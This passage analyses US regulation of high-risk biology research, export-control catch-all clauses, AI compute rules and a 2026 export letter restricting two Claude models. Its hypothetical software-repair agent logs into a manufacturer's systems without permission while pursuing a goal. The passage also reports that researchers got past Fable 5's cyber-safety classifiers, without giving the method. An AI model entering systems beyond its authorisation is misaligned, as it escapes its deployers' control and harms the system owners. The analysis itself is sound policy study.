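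"Independent" here means separate from the scientists and their university. Federal funding agencies set up the panel, which is made up of officials and outside experts. Britschgi notes that creating a body outside the department that funds the research would take an act of Congress. Members of both houses introduced bills for an independent board in March 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

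A false "no" is the easiest way around all this, since it ends the process before the university's committee or the panel sees the project. To deter it, the panel may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, though it could comply without auditing any. Scientists or institutions that deliberately make a false attestation can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Funding agreements must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements.

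### When an experiment produces a surprise

Researchers also have to keep checking their work after they receive funding. If a project that did not go through the panel starts to look potentially dangerous, the researcher should halt it, analyse the risks with the university's committee and inform the funder. If any project may meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours.

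This duty, unlike the similar one in the 2014 policy, applies to any biological agent and starts as soon as the research "may" qualify, before an outcome has appeared. A "failure to recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous research can lead to the five-year exclusion, so a scientist could lose funding for honestly overlooking a warning sign as well as for hiding one. An employer may also be held responsible for a violation by its staff.

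A rule like this for the hypothetical software-repair agent would begin with a list of bad outcomes, such as entering a computer system without its owner's permission. The extortionist's use would fall under "seeks" if someone discovered his intent. He would sign a false attestation, and an audit might or might not detect it. The agent's unplanned login to the manufacturer's systems would fall under "achieves", and the hospital's team would have to stop the agent and report the login within a day.

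But the team learned of the login only after two days, when the manufacturer called. A virologist examines the results of her own experiment, whereas people use an agent partly so that they don't have to watch it work. A 24-hour limit would do little unless the deployer also had to monitor the agent's logs, and a penalty for failing to recognise a bad outcome would give the deployer a reason to do so. A rule for AI would also have to specify whether "seeks" covers only people's purposes. Nobody at the hospital wanted the agent to log in, but it did so in pursuit of a goal.

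### Research abroad

For work outside the United States, the policy adds a test based on who does the research and where. Federal agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or any by an institution or individual of concern elsewhere abroad, whatever the research is about. The policy's definition of life-science research covers every discipline of biology, so a harmless study of wheat genetics would lose its funding if it took place in a country of concern. The 2025 order gives China as its example of such a country.

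In other countries, funding depends partly on the content of the research. If the research could reasonably pose a threat and the country's oversight is inadequate, an agency may fund it only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to manage it.

The government has abandoned its list of pathogens, but it now needs a list of entities, because a test based on identity is quick to apply once the names are listed. The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries had 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to draw up the list, and they must update it at least once a year.

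### The exemption for computational work

Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves an entity of concern. The exemption covers software that designs new biological agents. Once a proposal includes plans to make or modify such an agent in a laboratory, the ordinary tests apply. A scientist could therefore use federal money to design a more transmissible virus with an AI model, but not to build it.

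This boundary is easy to apply and spares a lot of harmless modelling, but it is hard to reconcile with the policy's own definition of harm. If an information hazard can count as a significant negative consequence, a finished design for a dangerous virus is plausibly one, and somebody other than the designer could build it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration had warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to synthesise pathogens, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out. The 2026 policy provides only for OSTP to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group has no deadline and no stated power to stop a project.

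Private research is a larger gap. An institution that takes any federal life-science money must evaluate all its research, whoever funded it, and report the dangerous or potentially dangerous part to its main funder each year. Institutions without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. The U.S. Government acknowledges that a complete ban would require new legislation.

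### Progress by late 2026

The timetable called for the review panel by October 18 and agency guidance by November 17, though another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027. NIH used the November date in its July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and explained that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were in place.

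On November 24, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy under "future" changes, with advice that institutions keep watching for guidance. The page was current enough to include NIH guidance on synthetic DNA from November 13, so NIH had probably missed the November date. There was no public sign of the list of entities of concern either, although the policy requires officials to publish it only "as appropriate". Some of the projects that NIH suspended in July 2025, initially as a temporary measure, may have been waiting for about 16 months.

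### The case for the policy and the case against it

The government argues mainly that one standard now replaces several. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the old policies as "complex and subjective" and the new one as a "single, clear standard" that makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

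The claim about accountability has some merit. Under the 2017 framework, the health department's panel could review only what funders sent it, and it reviewed four projects. Now a scientist and a university have to put their names to each "no" answer, and the panel can check a sample of them. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. A reasonable answer is that funders referred so few projects under the earlier framework.

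The claim about clarity is weaker. The policy sets one standard, but that standard depends on "substantial" risk and "significant" consequences, which are as subjective as anything in the policies it replaced. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a summary of *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said she thought the government meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease.

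The policy is likely to discourage some legitimate research, even if nobody intended that. A scientist who fails to identify a dangerous project can lose five years of funding, and so can the university, so a cautious university will refer doubtful cases or discourage them. But some scientists may under-report, because flagging a project means extra paperwork, months of delay and perhaps a refusal.

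Critics also fear that the country will lose research it needs for the next outbreak. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but argues that the policy's categories are so broad that shutting down the work they cover would impede the response to infectious disease. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training. The health department replies that it will keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostics.

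The ban still allows funding for gain-of-function studies that fall short of the dangerous category, and how many do depends on where the panel sets "substantial risk". Some critics overstate the ban. Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection control at a Californian hospital, told Infection Control Today that it completely ends funding for gain-of-function studies.

The July 2025 suspensions are the best evidence so far on how officials apply an outcome-based definition, and they support the complaint about vagueness. They are weak evidence about the new procedure, because NIH chose those 40 projects under the order's shorter definition, with no panel to review its choices and no audit of the projects it left out. They also don't show how much useful research the country lost, since nobody knows what the projects would have found. The panel must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which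 should show how often it considers a risk substantial, but the policy doesn't require the report to include how many negative attestations were audited or how many of those were wrong.

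## Export-control catch-all clauses: licensing by end use and end user

Governments that control trade in dual-use goods publish lists of technical specifications, and anyone who wants to sell a matching item abroad may need a licence. Since the early 1990s, the US and European governments have also had catch-all clauses, which require a licence for unlisted items when the end use or end user is of concern. These clauses make intended use a trigger for licensing. Because the intention that counts is the buyer's, the seller has to find out about a stranger, often in another country.

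### What a control list covers

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations. The core of the system is the Commerce Control List, which gives each restricted item a classification number (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Entries usually depend on measurable properties. For example, a freeze-dryer that can be sterilised with steam, gas or vapour is on the list if it can collect at least 10 kilograms of ice in 24 hours, but less than 1,000.

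The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold for data-centre chips at 4,800, with a lower one for chips that have high performance for their area.

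Export-control lists classify products by capability. An engineer can measure a product once, and its classification is then the same for every customer, although the need for a licence also depends on the destination. But a weapons programme also needs ordinary goods that the lists leave out, such as paint, pumps and computers. If officials lowered the thresholds enough to cover these goods, they would have to license a large share of the world's industrial trade.

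According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the US government created its catch-all clauses in the early 1990s to control widely available goods that could help somebody make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. President George H.W. Bush's administration announced the plan in December 1990, a month before the Gulf War. UN inspectors later found ordinary Western industrial equipment in Iraq's weapons programmes.

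### Any item, a weapons use, and knowledge

The original US clauses are in three sections of the regulations: 744.2 on nuclear activities, 744.3 on missiles and drones, and 744.4 on chemical and biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) gives their text. An exporter can apply each section by answering three questions:

1. Do the regulations apply to the item? They apply to nearly everything of US origin, including software and spare parts, and to some foreign-made goods. The item doesn't have to be on the control list.
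2. Will somebody use it in an activity that the section names?
3. Does the exporter know this at the time of the export?

If all three answers are yes, the exporter needs a licence.

Section 744.2 covers work on nuclear explosives and some civilian work that could contribute to a bomb, such as separating isotopes, even if international inspectors monitor the plant. It doesn't apply to exports to certain trusted countries, which are listed. Section 744.4 covers chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world, at every stage from design to stockpiling and repair. It also covers complete factories for certain precursor chemicals, except in Australia Group countries, which coordinate their controls on such exports.

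Section 744.3 covers items for rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in countries that the US lists for missile concerns. It also covers items for rockets and drones of any range, almost anywhere, that would deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who knows that an item is for a rocket in one of the listed countries, but can't find out the rocket's range or what it will carry, also needs a licence. Catch-all clauses usually don't require a licence when the exporter lacks such details.

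Purpose determines who has to apply for a licence, but BIS considers more than purpose when it decides whether to grant one. It refuses a missile, chemical or biological weapons application if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon, so reviewers have to assess what the item can do. In nuclear cases they ask whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. They also consider observed behaviour by checking whether the buyer has engaged in clandestine procurement.

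A companion section, 744.6, bars Americans and US companies, wherever they are, from supporting these weapons programmes, even with foreign goods or published software that the export rules don't otherwise cover. CSET points out that it was therefore already illegal for an American to use an AI model to develop a biological weapon, whoever made the model. Other sections extend the catch-all approach to some military customers. For example, exporters need a licence to send any item covered by the regulations to Russia or Belarus for a military end use.

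### Knowledge and red flags

In these regulations, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true or will become true. The definition, as reproduced by GW Thompson Law, lets officials infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". According to a compliance article from NYU, US foreign bribery law has used the same standard since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents. The export regulations have used it since 1996.

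The definition does not put a number on "high probability", but it is much more demanding than the "non-trivial likelihood" test in the biology policies. An exporter who saw a 5% chance that a pump would end up in a missile factory would not have "knowledge". In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a test of what a reasonable person would have known, but the old wording is still in force.

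A red flag is an abnormal circumstance that suggests a forbidden end use, end user or destination. BIS's examples include a buyer who declines routine installation and training, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and a freight company listed as the final destination. An exporter who sees a red flag has to resolve it before proceeding with the sale. If there are no red flags, BIS generally allows the exporter to rely on what the buyer says.

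Exporters may not "self-blind", BIS's term for avoiding information that could show the need for a licence. If a sales manager tells staff never to ask what customers make, and a customer turns out to make nerve gas, BIS can treat the company as having known. It is less clear whether a company counts as knowing information that it received but may not have read. GW Thompson Law questions a case in which officials relied on an outside tip-off without addressing whether the recipient had read it.

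If a rule for AI agents copied this definition, the provider of the hypothetical software-repair agent would be in the exporter's position. If the extortionist, who claims to be a contractor, couldn't show that the hospital had hired him, the provider would have a red flag to resolve before letting him continue.

The agent's unplanned login to the manufacturer's systems would be harder to cover, because no one knew about or suspected it at the time. But a provider whose logs showed several such logins would be aware of a high probability of more. The rule would then have to depend on the agent's likely behaviour as well as the customer's intended use. The export clauses depend only on the use, because a pump does only what its owner arranges.

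### When the government informs the exporter

Exporters often know less about their customers than intelligence agencies do. Sections 744.2 to 744.4 therefore also let BIS tell a company that it needs a licence. The notice, known in the trade as an "is-informed" letter, can cover one shipment or all exports of specified items to a certain end user.

BIS can require a licence by notice if it finds an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used in or diverted to one of the named activities. It doesn't have to show that anyone knows of a weapons use. A senior BIS official must give or direct the notice. The official can give it orally but must follow up in writing within two working days. If the goods are already in transit, the exporter has to stop until it gets a licence. A company can't treat the absence of a notice as permission, because the first route still applies.

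BIS can also act by letter before it writes a public rule. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get a licence before selling its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. The public restrictions on AI chips followed about six weeks later. In June 2026 Anthropic received a letter about two of its Claude models.

A letter from BIS is fast, but it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product may be free to make the sale. Outsiders may also never learn what evidence the letter was based on. BIS can instead inform everyone at once by amending the regulations, but then the buyer finds out too.

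### The European clauses

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 lists dual-use items in Annex I and has a catch-all clause in Article 4. The clause covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that could deliver them. It also covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military equipment already exported illegally from the EU.

What an exporter of an unlisted item must do depends on how much it has learned:

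- If the national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for one of these uses, it needs an authorisation (the EU's word for a licence).
- If it is aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation.
- If it only has grounds for suspicion, it needs an authorisation where the member state's own law says so.

The regulation doesn't define "aware". In 2024 guidelines on Article 5, the European Commission interpreted the word to mean positive knowledge and said that a mere possibility of misuse was not enough. But it added that exporters must take steps to learn about the risks.

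Article 5, introduced in 2021, uses the same three levels for cyber-surveillance items. These are dual-use items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The uses of concern are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An item must therefore meet a design test as well as a use test. A general-purpose AI agent that a police force used to sort through dissidents' messages would probably fall outside Article 5, because it was not specially designed for covert surveillance.

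Article 5 refers to an exporter's awareness "according to its due diligence findings", a phrase that does not appear in Article 4. The drafters evidently expected sellers of surveillance tools to investigate their customers. This expectation is easier to justify for a small industry with a few government buyers than for all exporters of pumps.

### An unlisted freeze-dryer

A trading company in a country under no embargo orders the 8-kilogram freeze-dryer. It says a dairy will use the machine to preserve yoghurt cultures. It turns down installation and training, and gives a freight company's warehouse as the final address. The real customer is a military laboratory that works on biological weapons.

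| Situation | Seller in the United States | Seller in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The seller learns about the laboratory | Needs a licence under section 744.4; BIS refuses it if the machine would make a material contribution | Must notify the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| The seller notices the odd details but asks nothing | Has failed to resolve red flags; BIS may infer knowledge | Needs a licence only if national law covers grounds for suspicion |
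| The seller suspects nothing, but the government has intelligence | Needs a licence once BIS informs it | Needs a licence once the national authority informs it |
| Neither the seller nor the government suspects anything | Ships without a licence | Ships without a licence |

The US and EU systems differ most when a seller has doubts about the end use or end user. An American seller has to resolve those doubts before shipping. In the EU, a seller with the same doubts may have to apply for a licence in one member state but not in another.

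Neither system catches a buyer who prepares well. If the trading company had accepted the training and used the address of a real dairy, the seller would have seen no red flags. The control list would not have helped either, but it does not depend on the buyer's honesty. A 10-kilogram machine would have been on the list whatever the buyer claimed.

### Penalties, intermediaries and costs

Catch-all violations are harder to prove than violations involving items on the control list. BIS can fine a company for exporting a listed item without a licence, even by mistake. Under sections 744.2 to 744.4, it has to show that the exporter had knowledge of the restricted end use, unless it had already told the exporter that a licence was required. BIS can partly avoid this problem by naming foreign end users in advance on its Entity List, which sets out which exports to them need a licence, often including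 goods that aren't on the control list. CSET cites Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company that BIS added for allegedly trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation.

In 2006 BIS refused the American company PPG a licence to supply epoxy coatings for Chashma 2, a nuclear power plant in Pakistan. The coatings were ordinary industrial products, but the plant was subject to Entity List restrictions. PPG's Chinese subsidiary then supplied the coatings through a distributor in China. In December 2010 the subsidiary pleaded guilty, and the two companies' criminal and civil penalties totalled $3.75 million.

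Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design tools, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold to a customer that some of its staff knew was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List.

These cases show that the government can punish a company that deals with a forbidden end user through a distributor or an alias. They are weaker evidence that exporters can recognise a suspicious buyer on their own, because in both cases officials had already named the end user.

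A newer dispute also involves an intermediary. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, and says that some of those chips may have gone to China. The suspicion is unproven, but if it is correct, a very large trade got past a rule that depended on what the seller knew about its customer's customers.

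In the EU, national authorities decide when to inform an exporter and how to respond to a notification, so the clause is likely to work differently between countries. If one country refuses an order, the buyer can try a supplier in another. The second country must check for earlier refusals and consult the country that made them, but it can still approve the sale. This check protects against a repeated order only if the first country spotted the problem and recorded a refusal.

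The checking costs money even when no sale is suspicious. A manufacturer can compare a product with the control list once, but a catch-all clause requires it to consider each new buyer, for almost anything it makes. Cremean warns that excessive controls can reduce American companies' overseas revenue, impede supply chains and harm relations with allies. She is writing about export controls in general, and a catch-all clause is less restrictive in one respect, because most sales of unlisted goods still need no licence.

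The main benefit of a catch-all clause is difficult to measure. A seller who turns down a doubtful order for fear of penalties, which can include up to 20 years in prison, leaves no enforcement record. A weapons programme that has to buy through three front companies and pay more for worse equipment leaves none either. Few prosecutions could therefore mean that the clause deters violations or that the authorities fail to detect them.

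A catch-all clause is useful because a government can act on a secret report about one buyer without restricting everyone else's trade or publishing a new technical threshold. CSET argues that controls on what Americans do could also be useful for AI if officials can't define clear, enforceable technical thresholds for the systems that worry them. The same controls can apply to openly available models, whose spread licensing can't stop.

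CSET also describes the limits of the US clauses. They don't cover someone who develops an AI application without knowing that it could support a weapons programme and without hearing from BIS. They also don't cover foreigners abroad who use foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction, or activity that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreigners. An export rule therefore wouldn't apply if the extortionist, the provider and the hospital were all American.

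### Computing power for AI training: the May 2025 guidance

In May 2025 BIS explained how the catch-all clauses apply to the computing power that trains AI models. It was concerned with customers from Country Group D:5, the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, and from Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated* (2025) describes three situations in which a company may need a licence:

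- It exports advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company with headquarters in one of these places.
- It transfers chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training. A change of end use or end user counts as a transfer even if the chips stay in the same country.
- It is a US person, which can mean a company, and provides support or services that it knows may assist such training.

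Each case also requires knowledge that somebody will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This second condition limits the guidance considerably, because a company that trains a general-purpose language model may not have decided on all its uses, and the chip seller is two steps further away. The seller could know who was renting the chips and still not know what the finished model would be used for. BIS was concerned about the "potential" of AI training to enable such uses, which is a matter of capability, but the licence requirement depended on purpose.

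BIS again warned companies not to self-blind and listed red flags for data centres, such as being unable to confirm that they had enough power and cooling to run the chips. It also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. Being listed could hurt a data centre that depended on American chips more than a fine would.

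### Remote access: the November 2026 rule

The guidance left a dispute about cloud computing. As *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains, BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export regulations did not cover the provision of computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent one in another country. Officials wrote a new rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions in this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that federal documents now use for AI.)

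The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has knowledge that they are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The bureau released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, without the usual advance notice and public comment.

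The seller no longer has to know what the customer's AI model is for. BIS calls the rule an end-use control, but the end use is serving a customer headquartered in one of these places. The rule uses the location of the headquarters as a proxy for purpose. Location is much easier to check, at least when the ownership is public, and data centres and chip exporters have to investigate both direct and indirect ownership. But the rule treats a Chinese bank that wants to detect fraud the same way as a weapons laboratory, and BIS can distinguish between them only when it reviews licence applications case by case.

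Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP of combined computing power, or roughly 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 TPP each. The count includes data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. A customer might still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected providers. As chips improve, customers will need fewer of them to reach the threshold, as with the old supercomputer limits.

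The rule also takes purpose into account by exempting commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see on shopping sites and social media. BIS believes these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the computing power only for this purpose, and the exemption has reporting requirements. Both conditions are necessary because a customer could use the same chips to train a language model. Even with these conditions, somebody would have to check what was running on the chips.

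The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. This requirement depends on location and ownership and does not require a finding about the particular buyer. At the same time, BIS formally removed the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced.

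It is too early to judge the results. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the release, and public comments are open until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable", so companies may also dispute what the law was before November. Cremean, writing a year earlier, argued that controls on AI hardware in general bring limited benefits and could be counterproductive. Her argument also applies here if Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips buy more from Chinese manufacturers.

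The rule also covers data centres whose customers change after they buy their chips. If a data centre begins providing significant computing power to a company from a D:5 country or Macau, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

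AI agents change in a similar way when a deployer gives them new tools or new users. A rule like this one could require new approval for connecting the software-repair agent to the manufacturer's website. It could make the hospital responsible for getting that approval, since the provider might not know that anything had changed.

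## The June 2026 export letter on two Claude models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about its AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The controls lasted 18 days. Officials relied on a power meant to keep goods away from foreign military intelligence, but their main worry was what the models could do.

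### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. The government had tested Fable 5 before the release. A person close to the company said officials had also approved it, according to Freifeld's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

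Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past a safeguard on Fable 5's cyber capabilities. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied anywhere, including to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

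The order allowed Americans to keep using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US organisations, including some government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.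 Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and one of the export regulations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The section lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This is close to a capability trigger because it depends on the technology rather than on a particular buyer.

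Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, a catch-all clause, lets BIS require a licence by letter if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service or be used for its work. The clause applies to particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Lutnick did warn of that risk in the letter, according to Freifeld, whose news agency saw a copy. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. Anthropic also complained that he gave no specific details of the security concern.

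Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether his department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

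### Why lawyers called the use novel

Export controls had covered AI mainly through chips. In January 2025 the never-enforced AI Diffusion Rule extended them to model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Mayer Brown says that if the letter controlled the models themselves, Commerce was treating a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick didn't identify any item for which Claude was required.

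Treating access as an export was also new. When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer crosses the border. BIS's old advisory opinions that such access is not an export were still on its website when Lutnick wrote the letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needed more authority than it had. BIS's November rule on rented computing power avoids part of this problem by requiring a licence for the chips.

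To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the idea of a "deemed export". Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that a model is released when it answers a question. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

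The government could reply that users can copy a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude. According to the essay, the reply fails for the same reason as it does with object code, because the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make something a release. The reply is stronger as a policy argument, since Anthropic's complaints suggest that distillation does happen. But it would support a limit on bulk questioning better than a ban on every foreign user.

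In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers whether the models' answers could be the controlled item. An answer might count as technology if somebody needed it to develop or use attack software that the regulations already cover. Commerce would then have a reason to stop dangerous answers from reaching foreigners. To justify cutting off all answers, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical and points out that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning individual outputs.

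Third, the order was new in its reach. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls imposing a worldwide requirement on those grounds, regardless of country or end use, "without precedent". An accountant in Toronto lost access because of a clause about countries such as China and Russia. Officials could have argued that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose online as a Canadian accountant, but the officer could pose as an American too, so this is an argument for checking identities.

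### What each side said had happened

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary of that case, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic showed officials the bypass, the officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness". By this account, the government was reacting to the provider's conduct as well as the model's capability.

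Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, describes a much smaller problem. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute.

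After more testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. These claims are fairly easy to check because Anthropic named the models, but the company chose the tests and had a commercial interest in resuming sales. If the claims are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The argument about Anthropic's conduct remains unsettled, since the company didn't address in either statement the claim that it refused to fix or withdraw the model.

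Some people suspected that the government issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. However, on June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company, although Anthropic received an order after release rather than a request beforehand.

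Many security experts sided with Anthropic. On June 14, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. More than 80 people had signed by the next day, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports nearly 150 signatories a day later. Stamos told Axios that officials had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders have to obey such policies while attackers don't.

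Their argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already limited to defenders, than for Fable 5, which attackers could also try to use. Lutnick's June 26 exemption partly met the objection by restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but defenders abroad still had to wait.

### End use, capability, nationality and safeguards

Section 744.22(b) depends on end use, but officials can learn very little from a bypass about who is using a model or why. The clause better fits a concern Semafor had reported, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. If that was the problem, BIS could have required a licence only for that company.

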